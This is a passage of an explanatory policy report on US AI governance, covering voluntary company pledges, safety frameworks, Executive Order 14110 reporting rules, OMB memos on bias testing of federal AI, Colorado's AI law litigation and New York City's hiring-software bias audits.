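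The 53% average measures public evidence that companies kept their pledges, not their actual rate of compliance. The companies promised to publish evidence only under the pledge on public reporting, so a low score on another pledge may mean that a company did the work without disclosing it. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a detailed description of a company's defenses helps attackers. Still, for each of the three security questions, at least one company disclosed enough to meet it, so companies can publish some evidence without revealing all their defenses.

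Other features of the scoring made companies look better. Four of the 30 questions were about watermarking, and the eight companies with no audio or image models automatically received those 13 percentage points. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children for working with child protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

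The scores also cannot show whether the pledges caused the conduct being scored. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff, so the first group's extra time probably doesn't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the pledges better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety practices, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies, but their practices may also have fitted the pledges better.

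Some companies announced that they had kept their promises, but the researchers did not always agree. Salesforce cited its program that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not say that the program covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues suggest making such claims checkable by having companies publish a report six months after signing, saying what they did about each pledge and whether they would have done it anyway. A government could make this a condition of announcing the pledges at the White House, even without enforcement power.

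### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the leading American developers as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for finding, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from its models.

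This promise is easier to check than most of the White House pledges, because the document either exists or doesn't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that ten of the 16 had published a framework as of December 2025, while Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not. It lists IBM and Samsung in neither group. Nobody had the power to act on the missing frameworks.

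Promises to publish test results have caused more argument. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing a model's testing and limits, some weeks later. Critics, including a group of British lawmakers, said this broke Google's safety commitments. Google said the March version was experimental and that it was keeping its commitments. The White House pledges would not have settled the dispute, because they call for reports on "all new significant model public releases" within their scope but set no deadline and do not specify whether an experimental version counts. Google could argue that it was on time even if customers used the model for weeks before seeing the safety information.

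Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its own framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, according to Stelling and colleagues. A draft of that framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. xAI dropped them from the final version, and Grok 4 scored above the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks, including those of Magic and Nvidia, on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall came from measures at least one competitor had already promised to take.

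The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. Companies lost marks for phrases such as "may consider", which let them decide later whether to act. Most frameworks used such language for important steps such as pausing development. Nearly all lacked a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed.

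Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of conduct, while Stelling and colleagues graded written policies, so these percentages don't show that companies did worse in 2025 than in 2024. On the second measure, a careless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful company with a vague one. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, the third-highest scorer at 24%. They disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check it.

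Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and considers voluntary company commitments the weakest design. He includes them because they are what governs the most capable models in practice. Rost rated all six himself and acknowledges that another analyst might disagree on borderline ratings.

### What Executive Order 14110 made compulsory

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order covered many subjects, including civil rights and the government's own use of AI, but its main requirement for AI developers was in one short section. That section of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to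 security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and met certain other conditions.

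The two main thresholds fit together. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would need

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

to train a model that reached the reporting line. That is about 11.6 days. At 40% of the maximum, a more realistic pace, it would take 29 days. So the owner of a reportable cluster could produce a reportable model in about a month.

Developers had to report three kinds of information: their training activities and how they protected them, who held the model weights and how the weights were secured, and the results of red-team tests. The order did not require them to run those tests. It gave NIST 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines, and companies would then report results from tests based on them. Until then, they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities,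 influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

| Action | Who would have to do it | Compulsory under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Report training plans, weight security and red-team results | Developers above the threshold | Yes |
| Report large computing clusters | Their owners | Yes |
| Write red-teaming guidelines | NIST | Yes, for NIST |
| Follow those guidelines when testing | Developers | No |
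| Run a red-team test | Developers | Not expressly |
| Give government testers access to a model | Developers | No |
| Repair a flaw or delay a release | Developers | No |

Under the order, a developer that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no result to report. The order relied on the voluntary pledges to fill that gap. The Commerce Department said its reporting measures built on those commitments. Companies had already promised to test, and now they had to tell the government what they found. The mandatory reports could therefore be only as good as the voluntary testing. The reporting requirement also gave a company worried about bad results a small reason to run fewer tests.

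The pledges listed bias among the risks that red-teamers should examine, but the order largely left it out of its testing requirements. The order's definition of red-teaming mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs", but bias was not among the four topics that companies had to report on in the meantime. The order dealt with discrimination mainly in its civil rights provisions.

### The Defense Production Act

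Biden drew his authority over private companies from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the government ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. The act lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry can do.

When Commerce later proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), it said manufacturers were already putting AI into military aircraft, signals equipment and cyber defenses. Commerce argued that the government therefore needed to know whether the most powerful models were reliable and secure enough for such uses, and to prepare for adversaries who might use the same models to develop weapons.

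At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte objected to the order's use of the Defense Production Act, telling Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the act was meant to secure military supplies in wartime. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), Raimondo did not defend the legal basis directly and instead cited other uses of the act, such as for semiconductors. The foundation is an advocacy group that plainly shared Obernolte's view, so its account may be unfair to her. Obernolte later sponsored H.R. 9363, the 2026 bill on NIST's AI center.

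The act mentions industry studies, which gives Commerce a good argument for a survey, but a permanent duty to report safety tests every quarter is harder to describe as a study.

### The survey and the unfinished rule

Commerce initially moved quickly. On January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Raimondo said that month that companies would have to share their safety data "so we can review it", according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. She did not say what the government might do about anything it found.

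By the order's first anniversary, companies had answered the survey, telling the Commerce Department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). None of this reached the public, because the Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense.

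In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles export controls, proposed turning the one-time survey into a regular reporting requirement. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the earlier survey a "pilot", although companies had been legally required to answer it.

Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau every quarter if it was training a model above 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and 14 days to correct any incomplete answers. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The proposal did not specify a penalty amount.

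The burden of the rule looked light. The bureau estimated that compliance would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and it expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them rich. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The low end of that range is zero, which reflects a limit of the whole scheme. According to the Federal Register, the threshold in September 2024 was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use". The duty was aimed at the next generation of models, and most of the chatbots people were using fell below the threshold.

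Some critics, including Omaar (2024) in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds. The case against them is reasonable, because a developer with better methods can reach the same ability with less computing power. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would track the risk more closely, but officials would have to test a model before they knew whether the rule covered it. Biden's officials probably chose computing thresholds because developers can count training operations in advance.

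Comments on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024. Commerce never issued a final rule.

### The revocation and what outlasted it

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting requirement and for the proposed rule that would have implemented it. The pledges had never depended on the order, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them. NIST's guidance on generative AI also remained available for voluntary use. The AI Safety Institute survived too and became CAISI that June.

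The voluntary parts outlasted the compulsory part. The usual objection to governing AI by executive order is that an order lasts only as long as a president wants it, and that is what happened here. This weakness may also have affected companies before January 2025, because any company that expected a change of president had reason to answer the survey but put off building anything permanent around it.

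A final rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and take comments on it. Commerce took more than seven months after the survey to propose a rule, and then ran out of time to finish it. Even with a final rule, Commerce would have been enforcing a duty that the new president opposed, so the duty might have lasted only another year or so.

In the order's defense, it built capacity quickly. The Commerce Department reported that within a year it had staffed the AI Safety Institute, gathered a consortium of about 280 members, signed testing agreements with two leading developers and completed its first pre-release test of a model. If officials had waited in 2023 for Congress to create the institute, they would have had no testers when the next models arrived.

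The reply is right about the testers, but it is weaker on the compulsory part of the order. The institute got access to models through agreements that companies chose to sign, and they could have signed them without any duty to report. Perhaps the survey made companies more willing to sign, since they already had to hand over their results, but there is no direct evidence for that.

The effects of the compulsory reports are harder to judge because the reports are secret. One may have prompted an official to contact a company about a problem, which the company then fixed. Commerce had good reason to publicize such a fix in its anniversary announcement, which lists more than a dozen achievements. The announcement says that companies reported their test results but mentions no flaw that was fixed as a result.

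## Civil rights testing of the federal government's own AI

Executive Order 14110 placed few demands on AI companies regarding discrimination, but a president can set rules for the government's own AI without companies' consent. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, told agencies to test any AI that affects people's rights and to look for gaps between demographic groups. In April 2025 OMB replaced those rules with ones that still require testing but not comparisons between groups.

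Federal agencies can't decline this testing, unlike companies, which can decline testing by NIST. But each agency tests its own systems and judges the results itself, and the people those systems affect can't force it to do either.

### How software can discriminate without intent

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race, so its software can't use race to choose whom to audit. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, who had access to confidential tax records, estimated that the IRS nevertheless audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS commissioner confirmed the disparity that May.

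Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The researchers simulated other ways of choosing audits within that group. Black taxpayers weren't audited at a higher rate when the software picked the returns with the most unpaid tax, but they tended to be when it picked the returns most likely to contain any error, however small. So a seemingly technical decision about what the software should look for had a large effect on who got audited.

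Deleting race from the data doesn't prevent this kind of result, because other facts can stand in for it, as postal codes often do. A program trained on an agency's past hiring decisions will also learn the past managers' preferences, including ones they would have denied having.

American law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and a person who alleges it has to prove intent. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages one group more than others without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which concerned a company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991.

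In a disparate impact case, the employer can defend a rule that produces a gap between groups by showing that the rule is related to the job and necessary to the business. The applicants can still win if they identify another method that would serve the employer as well with less harm, and the employer refuses to adopt it. Evidence like the simulated audit rules would matter at this stage.

### The four-fifths rule

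Federal guidelines from 1978 gave employers a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact in hiring. The most successful group sets the benchmark, and a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of that benchmark generally signals a problem.

In a hypothetical example, an agency uses software to screen job applicants. The software passes 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 35 of 100 from group B.

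(35 ÷ 100) ÷ (100 ÷ 200) = 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

The software fails the test. It would have met the threshold if 40 people from group B had passed.

The rule is simple to apply but easy to misread, because one person can change the result when the numbers are small. If group B had only ten applicants, three passes would give a ratio of 0.6 and four would give 0.8.

The result also depends on which outcome the agency counts. Suppose a fraud detector clears 98% of benefit claims from group A and 80% from group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.82, which looks acceptable. But the same program flags 2% of claims from group A and 20% from group B, so people in group B are ten times as likely to have their claims held up.

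Neither calculation shows how many of the flagged people had done anything wrong. The agency must compare error rates to find that out, as NIST does with face recognition. Two groups can have the same selection rate even if the software makes most of its mistakes about one of them.

### The two memos compared

OMB's first set of rules, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024), gave agencies until December 1, 2024, to follow a list of minimum practices or stop using the AI in question. Shalanda Young's successor as OMB director, Russell Vought, replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025), which kept a list of minimum practices and the instruction to stop using AI that doesn't follow them.

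| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered AI | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | One class, "high-impact" AI |
| Exempting a use that OMB presumes to be covered | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
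| Discrimination | Look for significant performance gaps between groups, reduce harmful ones, and stop if the agency can't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | Describe any data on protected groups and the possible effects on civil rights, with plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Independent review | Someone who had no part in developing the system | The same, from within the agency |
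| Notice to individuals | Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them | No such requirement |
| Appeal | Timely human review, where practicable | Timely human review, when appropriate |
| Opting out | A human alternative, where practicable | Only from pilot programs, when possible |
| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |
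| Waivers | The chief AI officer may grant them and must report each one to OMB | The same |
| Other relief | Extensions of up to a year | Pilots "of limited scale and duration" are exempt |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Who checks | The agency, which reports to OMB | The same |

The memos are more alike than the politics around them would suggest. Under both, AI used to identify criminal suspects, assess immigrants or screen federal job applicants is presumed to be covered. Both exclude the intelligence agencies and national security systems. MeriTalk noted that the 2025 memo closely follows its predecessor, for example by requiring each agency to have a chief AI officer.

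The biggest change is in the row on discrimination. M-24-10 required agencies to measure whether a system worked worse for some groups than for others, while M-25-21 requires them to write down what harm the system might do. The newer memo also directs agencies to monitor systems for effects that may break civil rights law, which they probably can't do properly without comparing groups. Conscientious officials can therefore still run the older test, but those who would rather not know the results can just write a paragraph about possible impacts.

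Losing the notice requirement also weakens the right of appeal, which both memos keep. A person who doesn't know that software helped deny a claim has little reason to ask for a human to review it.

Either way, an agency may have to rely on the vendor. If the agency can't see the code, the model or the data, both memos let it send questions to the product and study the answers, or give the vendor test data to run through its own product and get the results back. Young's memo also encouraged agencies buying generative AI to ask for the results of red-teaming, including for discriminatory outputs. The purchasing advice in Vought's memo keeps performance testing but doesn't mention discriminatory outputs.

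Both memos also let a chief AI officer waive a practice that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency under pressure to clear a backlog could interpret that phrase broadly. The main check against this is that agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it, with exceptions for legally protected information.

### What agencies had done by 2026

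Agencies must list their uses of AI in public inventories, which are the best evidence of whether they followed either memo. Most early inventories were incomplete. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 20 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had supplied complete information about each one.

By December 2024, agencies had reported more than 1,700 uses of AI and put 227 of them in the classes that M-24-10 covered. The deadline for testing those systems was the same month, and Vought rescinded the testing rules about four months later. OMB could extend the deadline for a particular system by up to a year, so some systems may never have been subject to the 2024 requirements.

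The new deadline was a year away. In the meantime, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that immigration officers use on people they stop. ICE had been using the app since May 2025, and the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory lists it as both high-impact and deployed. When the department published the inventory in January 2026, ICE's entry listed the impact assessment as still to be done, and ICE was still developing its monitoring procedures.

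M-25-21 requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy a high-impact system, but gives them until April 3, 2026, to document that they have followed the minimum practices. ICE could cite the later date, so it is arguable whether it broke the rule. But officers had used the app on the public for more than eight months, and ICE had still not finished the impact assessment.

NEC, which supplies the app, did well in NIST's 2019 study, but good laboratory scores don't show how often the app misidentifies people on the street.

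The public knows about the unfinished assessment only because the department disclosed it. Inventories can show that an agency admits skipping a step, but they are much less useful for checking an agency's claim that it completed every step. To check that claim, an outside auditor would need the test itself, including which groups the agency compared, how many people the test covered, and what the agency did about any gap. I would trust ten published tests with those details more than a complete inventory that reports every step as done.

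### Why the people harmed can't sue under the memos

According to a footnote in each memo, the memo applies only to agencies and does not create any "rights or obligations for the public". So if a benefits office skips the required test and its software wrongly cuts off somebody's payments, that person can't ask a court to enforce the memo.

Some people who commented on the draft of M-24-10 asked for additional consequences when agencies failed to comply, according to the reply to comments by the Office of Management and Budget (2024). In the same reply, OMB cited its long-standing authority to set binding policy for agencies' information technology. The policy binds the agencies, but the body that enforces it answers to the same president. The sanction in the final memo was that an agency must stop using a system that didn't comply, and the agency's own officials would usually be the ones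 to discover the noncompliance.

People can still sue under older laws, though they need the right kind of harm:

- Federal employees and applicants for federal jobs can use Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment and recognizes disparate impact.
- People who apply for federal loans can use the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.
- Disabled people have protections in federal programs under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, though usually without money damages from the government.
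- Anyone can invoke the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection against a federal agency, but since *Washington v. Davis* in 1976 they have had to prove a discriminatory purpose.

The Administrative Procedure Act also lets a person challenge a final agency decision as arbitrary, whatever their race or sex. A court can set the decision aside under the Act but can't award damages.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organizations that receive federal money, such as a state benefits office, but not federal agencies. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination.

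When software discriminates, usually nobody intended it to, but outside employment and a few other fields, a person generally has to prove intent. Even a disparate impact case, which doesn't require proof of intent, needs figures for whole groups, and the agency holds them. Young's memo would have made agencies produce those figures and tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. It gave nobody a right to sue, but it could have supplied the evidence for a suit under another law.

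### What federal bodies now call bias

The official meaning of "bias" changed along with the testing rules. In October 2023 the White House used the word mainly for harm to people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice". Executive Order 14110 gave hiring, housing and health care as examples.

In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent new terms to the researchers and companies in the AI Safety Institute's consortium. In the earlier agreement, NIST had encouraged them to help identify and correct models that behaved differently according to a person's race, sex, age or wealth. In the new terms, it dropped the references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

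Executive Order 14281, which Trump signed on April 23, 2025, dealt with discrimination law in general. It set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close workers' complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations.

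An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate impact cases under Title VII themselves. But they have to pay for lawyers and statisticians, and they no longer have the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records.

In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide that some state laws and courts treat as a benchmark. The effect depends on how literally NIST takes the request. The framework mentions diversity, equity and inclusion mostly in its advice about who should work on AI. NIST could delete those mentions and keep a separate recommendation that organizations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The framework was still on NIST's main AI page on September 30, 2026.

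On the day he released the plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It bars agencies from buying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, unless the models are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The complaint had a real basis, since Google had paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in 2024 after similar errors embarrassed the company.

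In December 2025 OMB turned the order into purchasing rules in memo M-26-04. Vendors must supply documents such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, and give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. Under the order, a vendor may also have to pay the cost of removing its system if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles and didn't fix the problem in time. This raises L in the repair model. M-25-21 has no similar charge for vendors whose products make more mistakes about one race than another.

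Both kinds of bias can exist in one model, and a test for one won't find the other. A chatbot can be politically neutral and still write weaker job references for women. The order also covers only language models, while many of the systems that flag fraud, match faces or score applications are other kinds of software.

Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that NIST's new testing program, the AI Technology Evaluation, would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. The description doesn't include comparing results between demographic groups. Exclusive data should make it harder for developers to train their models on the answers, and NIST could add group comparisons later, as it did with face recognition. Until it does, a model could earn a high overall grade but perform badly for some of its users.

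### The civil rights criticism and the administration's reply

Civil rights organizations wanted more than Young's memo, M-24-10, even before Vought replaced it. In December 2023 the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published a model bill, the Online Civil Rights Act. It would require independent evaluation of an algorithm before use and further assessments afterwards, ban discriminatory algorithms, and let people sue. M-24-10 required testing, but it didn't require the testing to be independent or let people sue, and it covered only the government. Vought's replacement, M-25-21, removed the explicit requirement to compare groups.

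By 2026, advocates were also warning that new federal policies could hinder states from regulating discriminatory AI (Brown 2026, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*). If federal agencies stop pursuing disparate impact and also stop states from doing so, challenging it would be left to private lawsuits, which the law allows in only a few fields.

The administration has replied with arguments about speed and fairness. On speed, Vought told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold back AI. An April 2025 fact sheet, which MeriTalk quotes, recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". This argument has some merit, because a small agency that wants to try a translation tool might well give up when it sees a long list of assessments, leaving people who could have used the tool worse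 off.

The available numbers don't show a slowdown, however. GAO found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. Part of the increase may reflect better reporting, and most of M-24-10's testing duties weren't due until December 2024. The figures therefore can't rule out harm from the rules, but they give little support to the claim that the rules had already done much.

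The argument about fairness is more serious. Executive Order 14281 contends that disparate-impact liability pushes employers into racial balancing. If any large gap between racial groups can lead to a lawsuit, the safest course is to equalize the results, and the simplest way to do that is to treat people differently by race. The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009. New Haven had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because few Black candidates scored well enough, and the Court held that this discriminated against those who had passed.

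The strength of the objection depends on how the disparity is reduced. In the simulated tax audits, the gap disappeared when the software looked for unpaid money, which didn't require data on anyone's race. The researchers needed estimates of race only to measure the result. Giving each group its own passing score, however, makes the decision about an individual depend on race. M-24-10 required agencies to reduce harmful disparities but didn't specify which method to use. A better rule would have required agencies to measure disparities and barred them from using different standards for different groups, which might have answered much of the objection.

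The two sides also agree on more than they tend to admit. The Federation of American Scientists argues that risk assessments, inventories and ways to seek redress are important for public trust in the government's AI, and both memos contain all three.

### The federal case against Colorado's law

In April 2026 the administration took its argument about fairness to court. Colorado had passed Senate Bill 24-205, the country's first broad state law on AI discrimination, in 2024. The law would have required developers of "high-risk" systems in areas such as mortgage lending, college admissions and hiring, and the companies that used them, to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

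Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law firm Proskauer links the move to Executive Order 14365, which set out a process for challenging state AI laws.

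The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause in two ways. The law made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, which the department said in its court filing would require them to discriminate by race and sex. It also exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination", so in the department's view the state was forbidding some discrimination and permitting the rest. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

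The second point seems to me stronger, because an exemption that depends on the purpose of the discrimination is hard to reconcile with a rule that the government must treat everyone alike. If a court accepted the first point in full, it would also call into question the provision Congress put in Title VII that makes employers liable for unintentional disparate impact.

Another official, Brett Shumate, said laws like Colorado's force AI models to "produce false results". That can happen if a model predicts loan defaults accurately and a regulator insists on equal approval rates, because the lender may then have to depart from the predictions. But a model that learned from biased decisions is already producing false results, and correcting it makes it more accurate. Telling the two cases apart requires testing the model.

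The case decided very little. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law on April 27. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, so the 2024 law never took effect. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but lawmakers had been trying to revise the law since 2024, and attempts in a regular and a special session had failed in 2025. The 2024 law's own sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

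Colorado's new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated systems that make important decisions about people, but it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that it also drops the requirements for risk management programs, impact assessments and reports to the state attorney general. Companies must still tell people when they have used such a system to make an important decision about them, and people who get an adverse decision can correct wrong information about themselves.

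Of the 2024 approach's two requirements, Colorado has kept only notice to people, and the federal government, in M-25-21, has kept only the impact assessment. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189*, the Colorado bill as introduced would require the attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a violation where a fix was possible, and would create no new right to sue.

A federal proposal still singled out the old law after its repeal, Sequeira (2026) reported in July in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In a proposed policy statement, the FTC warned that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. In 2023 the FTC had acted against Rite Aid, which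 hadn't checked its face recognition system for bias. Under the proposed policy, a company might have to explain itself to the FTC if it checks for bias, finds a gap and corrects it because a state told it to.

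## New York City's compulsory bias audits for hiring software

Colorado replaced its 2024 law before it took effect, so that law provides no evidence on whether compulsory bias testing works. New York City, however, has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain hiring software to have it audited for bias every year and to publish the results. It was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The city can fine employers that don't comply, a power that NIST lacks.

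### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, rank or sort people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion, but only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

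Coverage therefore depends partly on how an employer uses the software. Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring résumés. The law applies to the first because it bases 40% of its decision on the score and 30% each on an interview and a work sample. It doesn't apply to the second, which weights all three equally, and applicants can't see this difference.

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but doesn't need the city's approval. The employer must post a summary of the results in the jobs section of its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and what it assesses. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available,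 but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for missing audits and notices, but not for biased software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) tells employers that the law does not require any specific action in response to an audit's results. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the department refers complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

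### From applicant counts to an impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In the department's worked example, a résumé-screening program selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, and white applicants have the highest rate.

170 ÷ 390 = 43.6%

412 ÷ 797 = 51.7%

43.6 ÷ 51.7 = 0.84

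The employer would publish an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. This is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. If the program had selected nine fewer Black applicants, the ratio would have been just below 0.8.

Audits must also report ratios for combinations of race and sex, some of which include very few people. In the same example, the program selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do. This avoids misleading figures, but the audit then does little to protect small groups. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

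The example also leaves out 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such gaps can matter. If all 250 were Black and the program had rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out of 640 and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If it had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing data make the published ratio of 0.84 less certain.

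Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, far more applicants lacked this information than had it. Where audits gave enough information to calculate the range of possible ratios, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8 in the worst case. That figure would drop to 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

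### What the ratio misses

The law requires comparisons only by sex and by race or ethnicity. A program that scores recorded interviews could mark down every applicant with a speech impairment, or reject most applicants over 50, and still have perfect impact ratios.

The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool predicts job performance either. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 for every large group but be useless for hiring. A tool with a ratio of 0.7 might be testing a skill the job requires. An employer sued for disparate impact would need evidence that the job requires that skill, but the required audit doesn't include any.

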